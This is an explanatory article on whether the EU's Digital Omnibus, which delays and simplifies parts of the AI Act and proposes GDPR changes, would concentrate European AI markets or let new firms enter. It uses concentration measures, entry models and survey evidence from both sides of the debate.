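# Would weaker AI regulation in Europe concentrate the market or bring in new competitors? The arguments and the evidence

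## Which European rules are being weakened, and how competition is measured

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence chiefly through the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers any company selling AI systems in the 27 member states, wherever it is based. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to lighten the AI Act and several laws on data and privacy in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Part of that package is now law, and part is still under negotiation. Its supporters and critics disagree about whether lighter rules will bring new firms into European AI markets or give the largest firms, most of them American, a still bigger share. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different rules in mind or count competitors in different ways.

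### The AI Act and who owes what

Most duties in the AI Act depend on what people use a system for and get stricter with the harm that use could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk.

The top tier now bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

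Most of the AI Act's paperwork applies to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Others are safety components of products, such as surgical robots, that EU safety law already covers. The Act covers the two groups in separate annexes, with separate deadlines.

Systems in the next tier down are subject only to transparency duties. Chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, and providers of systems that generate images, sound or text must mark the output so that software can identify it as synthetic. All other systems, such as spam filters and video games, are subject to almost no duties.

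The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because one model can serve thousands of uses. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test for severe risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them.

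Within each tier, the Act divides the work between "providers" and "deployers". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes them as developers and users. If a software company sells a CV-sorting tool to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. The provider must run a risk-management process, check its training data, write the technical documentation, design the tool so that a person can oversee it, and operate a quality management system. Before the first sale, it must also complete a conformity assessment, a check (often by the provider itself) that the system meets the requirements. The deployer has far fewer duties, and they are less expensive. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge, keep the logs, and inform the workers.

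A start-up that turns another company's general chatbot into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties that come with it. The original supplier must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing. The Omnibus spelled out this obligation and added fines for breaching it. The obligation does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which it can do in its terms of use.

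### Rules that impose costs and rules that open markets

The AI Act imposes costs on firms by making them document, test, disclose or limit what they do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, does the same. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent, to handle information about identifiable people. It must tell those people what it does with the information, give them access to it and often delete it on request. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

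The Digital Markets Act, by contrast, applies only to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the Commission designates, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Gatekeepers may not rank their own services above those of rivals, must let business customers deal with users outside the platform, and may not pool personal data across their services without consent.

EU merger control requires companies above certain sizes to notify the Commission before they merge. The Commission can forbid the deal, or attach conditions, if it would significantly impede effective competition. The guidelines for those decisions are also due to be revised, and EPRS's October *Plenary round-up* (2026), from the European Parliament's research service, lists a debate on the revision.

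Merger control and the Digital Markets Act are market-opening rules, which restrain dominant firms so that rivals can reach customers, data or infrastructure. "Deregulation" can mean loosening these rules or cost-imposing ones, but the two can have opposite effects on competition. Relaxing a cost-imposing rule saves money for every firm under it, including small ones, whereas relaxing a market-opening rule saves the dominant firm money and may leave its rivals without access to customers. Someone can therefore consistently support relaxing one kind of rule and oppose relaxing the other.

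The line between cost-imposing and market-opening rules is a little blurry. The GDPR gives people a right to take their data to another service, which helps rivals, and the AI Act's hand-over duty for suppliers helps small firms that build on other people's systems. The Omnibus is mostly about cost-imposing rules, but its data part would also largely repeal a mildly market-opening one, a 2019 regulation that makes online platforms explain their rankings and terms to the businesses that sell through them. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's ground for the repeal is that the newer Digital Services Act made much of the regulation redundant.

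### What the EU has loosened so far

The Commission published the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as two proposals, one on AI and one on data, privacy and cybersecurity. It estimated that the package would save businesses up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029, Rijo reports. The AI proposal became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

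The official reason for the haste was that Europe was not ready. Firms were due to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell them how were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would supervise them. The main changes are these:

| Provision | AI Act as passed in 2024 | After the Omnibus | In what sense weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
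| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Duties from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 | Delay |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 | Delay |
| Marking of synthetic content by systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 | Delay, now over |
| Simplified technical documentation | For small and medium-sized firms | For small mid-caps too | Cheaper compliance |
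| Simplified quality management | For microenterprises | For small and medium-sized firms generally | Cheaper compliance |
| Registration of systems that escape the high-risk label | Full entry in the EU database | Entry with two items fewer | Cheaper compliance |
| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Firms must ensure it | Firms must support its development, to no set level | Lower standard |
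| Definition of a safety component | Broader | Excludes parts that serve only convenience, efficiency and the like | Lower standard, or clarification |

The final text is less generous than the Commission's proposal, which would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. Parliament insisted on fixed deadlines, and the final text includes them.

The 2024 Act lets a provider exempt a system that falls under a listed high-risk use if the provider judges that it poses no significant risk, such as a tool that only tidies up the format of job applications. In return, the provider must document its reasoning and enter the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the database entry, and summaries of that proposal still circulate as if they described the law. Europe's data protection authorities objected to the change in January 2026, according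 to the slides of *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The entry is still required, with two fewer items to fill in. Providers must also still document the assessment, and authorities can ask to see it.

"Small mid-caps" are firms that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, which stops at 250 employees, but have fewer than 750 staff. Lawmakers worried about the sudden burden a growing firm would face when it lost its small-firm privileges. Besides the simplified documentation, small mid-caps get priority access to any EU-level "sandbox" (a supervised space for testing new systems) and lower ceilings on fines. For most breaches of the Act, the maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small mid-caps it is now the lower of the two. A small mid-cap with a turnover of 100 million euros therefore faces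 a maximum of 3 million euros instead of 15 million. Fines for the banned practices have not changed.

A separate package, Omnibus IV, makes a similar change to other laws. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) lists the GDPR among the regulations whose relief for small firms would extend to small mid-caps. Negotiators settled on a different threshold for this package, fewer than 1,000 employees, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026). Parliament voted on the package in its second November session, as EPRS's November *Plenary round-up* (2026) shows.

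The AI regulation also strengthened some controls. It added the ban on sexual deepfakes and gave the AI Office, a department of the Commission, sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside very large platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, and these powers apply mainly to big firms.

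### Three meanings of "weaker"

A rule can become weaker because it requires less, because complying with it costs less, or because it starts later. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for a committee of the European Parliament, distinguishes administrative simplification from more substantive change. Delay needs a separate category. Under this classification, the AI part of the Omnibus mostly delays rules, though it also makes some compliance cheaper for smaller firms and lowers standards slightly. Evidence on the effects of abolishing a rule therefore does not apply to it directly.

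The distinction matters for competition because each kind of change saves money for different firms. A lower standard helps everyone who sells the product. A simplified form open only to firms below a certain size helps those firms against their larger rivals. A delay is harder to judge because it postpones spending for firms that had not yet prepared, but doesn't help those that had and makes their early effort look like a mistake.

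The delay also becomes a permanent exemption for some systems. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly, and one unit sold before then exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If one maker of CV-sorting software launches in 2026 and leaves the design alone, and another launches in January 2028, only the second has to complete a conformity assessment. This exemption existed before the Omnibus, but the postponement gives firms another sixteen months to qualify for it. How much it protects early sellers depends on what counts as a significant change, and the advantage may be short-lived because AI products change often.

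### The data part is still a proposal

The other half of the Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies, is not law. The member states have agreed a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but kept the idea of an explicit legal ground for training AI on personal data without consent.

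Talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission can start only when Parliament has a position too. In March, Tar (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws* that lawmakers were aiming to vote in February 2027. In late October, Cornelißen (2026) still gave that as the expected month in *Daten-Omnibus*, but warned that any line of the text could change before a final deal. The vote could slip. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes the changes, reports in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break, your rights are not* that the political groups in Parliament disagree on parts of the file. On 19 November 2026, a year after the proposal, a coalition of civil society groups, unions, academics and companies was still urging lawmakers not to weaken data protection (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel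 aux législateurs*, 2026). Until the Omnibus is adopted, any claim that it loosens data protection in Europe is a forecast.

### There is no single AI market

The AI supply chain starts with chips. Nvidia designs most of the processors used to train large models, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Cloud companies, led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing power. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and France's Mistral use that power to train general-purpose models. At the end of the chain, thousands of firms sell applications for particular jobs, such as reading X-rays or drafting contracts.

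Each layer has different sellers and customers, and so a different degree of concentration. A hospital choosing software for its X-rays has many suppliers, while an AI laboratory that wants tens of thousands of advanced chips has very few, so an average across layers would not describe either buyer's situation. Even within a layer, measured concentration depends on how the market is defined. General chatbots and coding assistants may be one market or two, and the market may be Europe or the world. Some companies also span several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications.

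The layers also depend on each other. If a hundred new application firms all rent their model from the same supplier, concentration falls in the application layer but rises in the model layer.

The Omnibus eases the rules more for some parts of the AI supply chain than for others. It postponed duties on uses such as hiring and credit, which fall mostly on firms that sell applications. It left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged, and neither the Omnibus nor the AI Act regulates the supply of chips. If the postponement changes market structure, the change is most likely to appear among firms that sell applications.

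### Measuring concentration and entry

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. One takes each firm's market share in per cent, squares it, and adds up the squares. A market with countless tiny firms scores near 0 and a monopoly scores 10,000. With four firms holding 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the sum is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

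Squaring gives large firms most of the weight, so the leader here has 40% of the sales but contributes more than half of the index. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives a more intuitive measure, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. For this market it is 3.3.

Suppose the smallest firm leaves the market, perhaps because it cannot afford to comply with a new rule, and its customers spread over the others in proportion to their size. The remaining shares become 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%, and the HHI rises to about 3,580. If the firm with 20% bought it instead, the shares would be 40%, 30% and 30%, and the HHI would be 3,400, which is 400 points higher than before the merger. The Commission uses such calculations to screen mergers. Under its 2004 guidelines, it is unlikely to see a problem when the HHI after a merger between competitors stays below 1,000. Above 2,000, it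 normally looks more closely if the merger adds 150 points or more.

Competitive entry means that new firms start selling and take customers from existing firms. Researchers often cannot observe the customers, so they count company registrations, venture capital deals or new apps in a store instead. These counts give a firm with three users the same weight as one with three million.

As a result, the number of firms and the HHI can rise together. In the four-firm example, ten start-ups might enter and each win 1% of the market, while the leader grows from 40% to 50% and the other three firms shrink to 25%, 10% and 5%. The number of firms would then rise from four to fourteen, and the HHI from 3,000 to 3,260. Researchers would conclude that competition had strengthened if they counted start-ups, but weakened if they measured market shares.

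Contestability is how easily a new firm could challenge the present ones, whatever their shares today, and neither number measures it. The Digital Markets Act is formally a regulation on "contestable and fair markets". A firm with 80% of a market may have to treat its customers well if they can leave in an afternoon, while four equal firms, with an HHI of only 2,500, may face little pressure if switching takes a year or newcomers cannot get the data they need. Economists cannot calculate contestability from sales figures, so they infer it from how difficult and expensive it is for customers to switch, how much a newcomer must spend before its first sale, and how often the leading firm loses its place.

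## The case that lighter rules let new firms enter

Providers of high-risk AI systems must pay for documentation, testing and a conformity assessment before their first sale, which makes the market harder to enter. Much of this cost is the same whether a provider has eight employees or 80,000. Supporters of lighter rules argue that large companies pay and stay in the market, while small ones drop the product or launch it outside Europe. If they are right, cheaper compliance would bring in new competitors, and the present rules partly shield the large American companies that many Europeans want to restrain.

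### Who makes the case

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, gave the argument its political weight in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), which he wrote at the request of the European Commission's president. He counted around 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, summarises his reasoning that larger firms, often from outside the EU, can absorb the cost of complying, while young firms may choose not to operate in the EU.

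Draghi (2025) went further a year later in a speech, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*. He asked the EU to pause the high-risk stage of the AI Act "until we better understand the drawbacks" and to radically simplify the GDPR, which he said had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% compared with American ones. He wanted authorities to judge AI models after release, by their demonstrated risks. He also asked for merger control that allows more consolidation in defence and space. That would relax a rule that keeps markets open, and the argument about compliance costs does not support it.

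Founders made the same case. In June 2025 Johannes Schildt, who founded the Swedish health company Kry, drafted an open letter asking the EU to pause the AI Act. Close to 30 founders, executives and investors backed it, including people from the AI companies Lovable and Synthesia, and the start-up news site Sifted published it on 30 June. Julia Elf, co-founder of Schildt's new company, told Sifted (*Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout*, 2025) that bigger players would probably be fine because they can afford lawyers, and that Europe would see "less innovation and more concentration".

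The European AI Forum, which represents AI start-ups and smaller firms, responded to a Commission consultation with *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025). It warned that preparing a high-risk system can cost tens of thousands of euros, enough to keep small innovators out of regulated markets and leave power with the incumbents. It asked for a delay of 12 to 24 months, a single impact assessment to replace the overlapping ones under the GDPR and the AI Act, and a presumption that a system complies once it has successfully completed a sandbox. Most of these changes would delay the duties or make them cheaper to meet without changing their substance.

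Law-and-economics writers make the broadest version of this argument. *A Europe Fit for the Age of Startups*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, accuses the Commission of promoting start-ups in speeches while barely examining in its impact assessments how the new digital laws would affect them. ICLE's evidence comes largely from studies of the GDPR. ICLE separately opposes the Digital Markets Act, a law meant to open markets, partly because many founders hope to sell their company to a large platform, and a start-up that a gatekeeper buys becomes subject to the gatekeeper's obligations.

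### How a fixed cost limits the number of firms

Suppose compliance costs €200,000 for each high-risk system, and two firms sell one system each. A firm with sales of €1 million spends 20% of its revenue on compliance, while a firm with sales of €10 billion spends 0.002%. The large firm probably sells more than one such system, but even if it sold fifty and paid the full amount for each, the bill would be only 0.1% of its sales. If the small firm otherwise keeps ten cents of every euro of sales as profit, it needs sales of €2 million just to cover the cost.

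We can use a standard economic model to calculate how many firms this implies. Suppose that all firms are identical and sell the same product, and that the price P falls linearly with the total quantity sold, Q: P = a − bQ. The constant a is the lowest price at which nobody buys, and b is how far the price drops with each extra unit. Each firm spends c on every unit it makes, plus a fixed cost F for being in business and a fixed compliance cost C.

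If there are N firms and each chooses how much to sell given what the others sell, each ends up selling

q = (a − c) / (b(N + 1))

and earns bq² before its fixed costs. New firms keep entering as long as that amount covers F + C. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the free-entry condition:

N = (a − c) / √(b(F + C)) − 1

With a − c = 100, b = 1 and F = 100, the market has room for nine firms when compliance costs nothing and four when it costs 300.

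| | No compliance cost | Compliance cost of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 9 | 4 |
| Units sold per firm | 10 | 20 |
| Units sold in total | 90 | 80 |
| Price above unit cost | 10 | 20 |
| HHI | 1,111 | 2,500 |
| Profit per firm after fixed costs | 0 | 0 |

Customers buy less and pay more, and concentration more than doubles. Each remaining firm sells twice as much as before but spends the extra income on compliance, so a rule can concentrate a market without raising firms' profits.

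Incumbents do profit if the rule exempts them. Suppose the nine firms in the first column never have to pay the 300, and four of them later close for other reasons. Each of the remaining five earns 278 before paying a fixed cost of 100. A sixth firm would earn 204 but have to pay 400, the fixed cost plus the 300, so nobody enters. The AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems already on sale could work the same way. The postponement gives start-ups more time to qualify for the exemption, but it would make the market harder to enter for those that come later.

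The formula also implies that compliance costs have little effect on the number of firms where other fixed costs are huge. If a − c is 1,000 and F is 10,000, the market again has room for nine firms, but the same compliance cost of 300 lowers that number only to about 8.9. Selling CV-sorting software resembles the first market and training a leading general-purpose model resembles the second, so the argument is much stronger for applications than for models.

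Real firms are not identical, and a compliance cost probably drives out the smallest ones first. The model also assumes that regulation does not make customers value the product more. If regulation increased buyers' trust in the product enough to raise a − c from 100 to 200, the market would support nine firms even with the compliance cost.

### Stigler, Djankov and the older argument about incumbents

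Economists suspected that regulation helps established firms long before anyone regulated AI. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under and benefit from it. He reasoned that an industry with political influence would prefer control over entry to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of the gains. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and that the federal deposit insurer had cut entry into commercial banking by 60%.

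Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways competed with trucks mainly on short hauls, and limits were stricter in states where the average rail haul was short. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks.

The AI Act has no obvious industry sponsor of this kind. Large technology companies have complained loudly about EU digital rules. *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, estimates that the EU's rules on digital services cost American firms up to $97.6 billion a year, of which only $2.2 billion is compliance. A lobby has an incentive to publish a high number, but firms that had obtained a rule for their own benefit would be unlikely to spend money attacking it. An article in ProMarket (2021) makes the broader objection that industries have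 opposed too many new regulations for Stigler's theory to explain how regulation begins. This objection does not undermine the fixed-cost argument, which requires only that small firms cannot afford to comply, whether or not large firms sought the rules.

Stigler also observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so regulators tend to favour them, though people who cite his paper today seldom mention this. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest got 3.8%. The AI Act's simplified forms and lower fines for smaller companies fit the same pattern.

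Three decades later, *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) reported the largest early test of rival theories of entry regulation. It recorded what an entrepreneur had to do to start a simple company legally in 85 countries in 1999, using government sources checked with local law firms. Canada required two procedures and two days, Italy 16 procedures and at least 62 working days, and the average country about ten procedures and 47 days. Countries with stricter entry rules did not have better products, less pollution or stronger competition, but they did have more corruption and a larger unofficial economy. More democratic governments regulated entry less, even at the same level of income.

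This is good evidence that many entry procedures served no public purpose, but it is weaker support for Stigler than people often assume. Djankov and his co-authors considered two explanations, that established firms obtain the rules to keep rivals out and that officials keep them to collect bribes, and concluded that their results pointed to the second. A comparison of countries at a single date also cannot show that the procedures caused the corruption. They deliberately studied a company exempt from industry-specific requirements, whereas the AI Act consists almost entirely of requirements tied to particular products and uses, so their study shows little about how the Act affects entry.

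### What small firms say

The most quoted European figures come from two surveys that the polling company TechnoMetrica ran in 2025 for the App Association, a trade group. The European survey, the App Association's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), covered 557 owners and senior managers of technology firms with up to 250 employees, recruited through online panels. Among those that develop AI products, 59% said regulation had delayed them, 14% of them significantly. The App Association reports that the share delayed was 44% in the American survey. More than a third of the European developers had removed or downgraded a feature to comply.

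The 15-point gap is probably real in some form, but it does not measure the effect of the AI Act. TechnoMetrica asked about regulation in general, almost a year before the high-risk duties were originally due to start. More than a fifth of the respondents were in Britain, which has no AI Act. The association also has an interest in the subject. Apple supplies more than half of its funding, according to a September 2022 Bloomberg report summarised by PYMNTS, and the association's list of laws that hold small firms back includes the Digital Markets Act, under which Apple is a gatekeeper.

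Several answers from the same respondents do not fit the argument well. Among the barriers developers reported, regulation ranked below computing and development costs, copyright concerns and model accuracy. Of all firms, 82% were at least somewhat confident that they could comply, and 61% expected regulation to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, while 16% expected it to slow adoption. Additional regulation would strengthen innovation, according to 59%. Firms that regulation was driving out of the market would be unlikely to answer this way, but a panel survey misses firms that have already left or never started.

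The association's estimate of losses from delays is unreliable. It puts the average loss at $109,000 to $375,000 per firm per year, mostly in savings that firms forgo while they wait for new AI models. To calculate those savings, the association multiplied a typical firm's operating expenses of $1.75 million by the share of firms that save money with AI, the share that face delays and two further fractions. It left out how much the firms save, a median of 8.9% in the survey. Including that figure reduces the loss from a twelve-month wait from $313,000 to about $28,000, and the top of the overall range from $375,000 to about $90,000.

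Other surveys have similar sponsors. Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), conducted by national AI associations and start-up centres, covered 113 start-ups from six countries and 15 venture capital firms, who were asked about a draft of the Act. Half of the start-ups thought it would slow AI innovation in Europe, and 73% of the investors expected it to make European start-ups less competitive. *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023) is based on interviews commissioned by DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, with nine firms it had picked from nominees for its own start-up prize. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act challenges 68% of European businesses, AWS report finds* describes a survey paid for by Amazon's cloud business, which put compliance at about 40% of companies' IT budgets. That figure is hard to believe because the Act's main duties had not yet started.

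Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, provide fewer numbers but draw on a more varied group of people. They conducted 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations and held a workshop with 15 participants. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association supported it. The researchers chose participants for variety, so the results cannot show how common a view is. Companies broadly supported the Act's approach, but some said that they avoided high-risk products, that investors had become sceptical, or that the rules weigh most on small firms. Some also saw compliance as a competitive advantage.

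### What compliance costs

Quoted costs of complying with the AI Act range from a few thousand euros to several hundred thousand. The higher figures include some from the German AI Association that appear in The Parliament Magazine's article *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The €31bn in the headline is a total for the whole economy.

| Source | Amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Hub France IA, 2022 | €160,000 to €330,000 | The expectation of half of 63 start-ups, under a draft |
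| German AI Association, 2025, in The Parliament Magazine | €300,000 a year | Operating cost, with over €200,000 listed for certification and €100,000 for staff |
| European AI Forum, 2025 | Tens of thousands of euros | Preparing a high-risk system |
| The App Association, 2025 | $5,000 to $25,000 a year | The most common expectation among small technology firms, for AI regulation generally |

Much of the spread comes from people counting different things. Most firms in the App Association's survey probably do not sell high-risk systems, so their low figure is not evidence against the high ones. People also mix up one-off and yearly costs, and some estimates may include work that a careful company would do anyway, such as testing and keeping records. None of the four figures comes from the accounts of firms that have completed the process, because the high-risk duties have not started.

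The totals for the whole economy depend even more on how many systems count as high-risk. In its original impact assessment, the Commission assumed 5% to 15%. In the 2022 survey, 33% to 50% of the start-ups thought their systems would be high-risk. If the cost per system stays the same, using the start-ups' figures instead of the Commission's makes the total two to ten times larger. But the start-ups were classifying their own products under a draft of the law, and the associations that surveyed them were campaigning to change it.

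The newest statement of this case, The App Association's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus Enters* (August 2026), cites Commission impact assessments that put the cost of compliance for one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros. It adds that the delay does not reduce this cost. The typical firm in the association's survey had sales of $2.15 million, so a bill of €200,000 would take about 11% of a year's sales. For a firm of that size that does sell a high-risk system, the fixed-cost argument is strong even if the true figure is half as large.

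### How many start-ups carry the heavy duties

Most AI start-ups will never pay such a bill. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, expects serious barriers to entry only for high-risk uses, which should be a small minority of applications. If he is right, relaxing the high-risk duties would do little to increase the total number of AI start-ups in Europe.

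Lighter rules could still greatly increase competition in particular markets. The free-entry condition applies to each market separately, and a hospital or a bank looking for software gains nothing from a surge of new image generators. If founders avoided building products for hiring, credit and medicine, those fields would become more concentrated even if the total number of start-ups stayed the same. Some companies told Hacker and colleagues that they avoid high-risk products, which is limited evidence that this happens.

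The simplified duties for smaller firms also answer part of the argument, because they lower the cost of compliance for the firms least able to pay it. The sponsors of the 2022 survey had already objected that start-ups intend to grow and would have to redo the work once they passed the size limit. The Omnibus postponed that problem by extending some of the relief to small mid-caps. However, a simpler form does not shorten the testing, and Meyers thinks the Act's real burden is its substantive requirements rather than the reporting.

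### Uncertainty as a cost of its own

Some of the harm that small firms describe comes from not knowing what the rules require. A start-up with €300,000 in the bank can survive a bill it knows will be €200,000. If the bill is equally likely to be nothing or €400,000, the expected cost is the same, but the start-up has a 50% chance of failing. Large companies can spread such risks across many products. Investors in a start-up may hold off, and Meyers warns that the Commission's power to add to the list of high-risk uses could destroy the business case for a product after they have funded it.

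Firms told the Commission that standards were late and that they also lacked guidance and compliance tools, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Many of the most vocal critics want standards and support more than they want the Act abolished. In its position paper on the Omnibus, the App Association supported the Act's risk-based approach and asked that the high-risk duties start only once standards exist. Its president, Morgan Reed, said in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) that he wanted a pause without weaker privacy protection.

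If uncertainty is the main obstacle, repeated changes to the law can make it harder for new firms to enter, even when each change makes the rules lighter. A delay helps only if someone uses the time to finish the standards. The European AI Forum estimates that firms need at least twelve months to implement them, so the standards had to be ready by the start of December 2026 for firms to meet the new deadline of 2 December 2027.

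## The case that lighter rules strengthen the largest firms

Some rules hold large firms back more than small ones. Limits on the use of user data, for example, have little effect on a company that has none, so it gains little when the law relaxes them. Critics of the Omnibus argue that much of the package relaxes rules of this kind, and that the largest firms would therefore gain most from it.

### Who makes the case

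*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), published by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, accepts that the package could reduce some paperwork for European businesses. But it warns that looser rules could entrench foreign technology companies in markets they already dominate. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded the privacy group noyb, argues that the changes bring smaller European firms no benefits while "opening the flood gates for the 'big guys'", as quoted by Linklaters, a law firm that disagrees with him.

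Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying, and its German counterpart LobbyControl add that the big technology companies shaped the proposals. In a 2024 submission hosted by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, civil society organisations asked the Commission for tougher competition enforcement. The submission predates the Omnibus, but it explains why the critics expect large firms to benefit from almost any opening: "they own the servers; they hold the data; they run the stores".

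### What the data provisions would allow

Developers can rarely ask everyone in a large dataset for consent, so they often rely on "legitimate interest", another legal ground in the GDPR, to train models on personal data. It allows processing without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh the company's. Lawyers dispute how far it covers AI training.

The Commission tried to settle the dispute with a new Article 88c. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the article allows companies to pursue the "development and operation of an AI system" as a legitimate interest, unless other EU or national law explicitly requires consent.

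The member states first rejected the idea and then accepted it. In their first draft, in early 2026, they dropped the Commission's new definition of personal data, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In a second draft, dated 15 April, they explicitly opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In October, the Council agreed a position that brought the article back as Article 88bis.

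| Data used for AI | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data | Developers often rely on legitimate interest, on disputed legal footing | Article 88c confirms legitimate interest as a ground | Article 88bis does the same and restates the right to object |
| Sensitive data, such as health data | Banned unless a listed exception applies | New exception for traces that end up in training data | Similar exception; developers must erase what they find or, if they cannot, keep it out of the model's output |
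| Pseudonymised data, with names replaced by codes | Generally covered, within limits set by a recent court ruling | Not personal for a holder unlikely to be able to identify people | Definition unchanged, but not personal for a third party that cannot identify people (Article 25a) |

Parliament may still change all of this. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 amendments that members have tabled on data protection and online privacy.

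Lawyers disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text makes almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, and that the safeguards it mentions would apply anyway. Cornelißen reads it more narrowly, because a company relying on legitimate interest must still weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it uses. According to C.H. Beck's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the German legal scholars Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers concluded that the Commission's version essentially confirmed what already applies. If they are right, the clause would give Google or Meta little they lack today, and start-ups would gain mainly some legal certainty.

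### Permission without data

A social network with a billion accounts and a start-up with no users might both want to train an assistant that understands everyday Slovene. Article 88bis would give both the same permission. The network could apply it at once to years of Slovene posts and chats on its own servers. The start-up could apply it to whatever it can collect from the public web, which the network can collect too. To train on private conversations, the start-up would first have to buy them or attract users.

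The provision on pseudonymised data, by contrast, in principle favours firms that lack data. Under the Council's Article 25a, such data stop being personal only for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. The network knows who its users are, so its own records remain personal data for it. A start-up that buys coded records from a hospital or a shop may not have to apply the GDPR to them. But it still has to find a seller and pay for the records, and a rich buyer can outbid it.

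Even where the large firm gains more, the small one does not necessarily lose. Take two firms that compete as in the earlier model of entry, with a price of P = 100 − Q. If the large firm spends c₁ on each unit and the small one c₂, the small firm sells

q₂ = (100 − 2c₂ + c₁) / 3.

Better data lets a firm deliver the same quality more cheaply. If the large firm's unit cost falls by d₁ and the small firm's by d₂, the small firm's sales change by (2d₂ − d₁)/3. The small firm loses sales only if the large firm saves more than twice as much per unit as it does.

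| | Before | Both save 3 | Large firm saves 12, small firm saves 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost, large firm | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| Unit cost, small firm | 40 | 37 | 37 |
| Sales, large firm | 30 | 31 | 37 |
| Sales, small firm | 15 | 16 | 13 |
| Price | 55 | 53 | 50 |
| HHI | 5,556 | 5,509 | 6,152 |

In the last column, the small firm loses sales although its own costs have fallen, and customers still pay less than before. The critics' argument requires a gap in savings of roughly this kind, but they do not measure one. To do so, they would need to know how much private user data improves a model compared with public data. Even the submission that AI Now hosts says that the core training material for large models often consists of public datasets, with private data giving an edge. That edge may be large for a model that targets advertising and small for one that reads X-rays.

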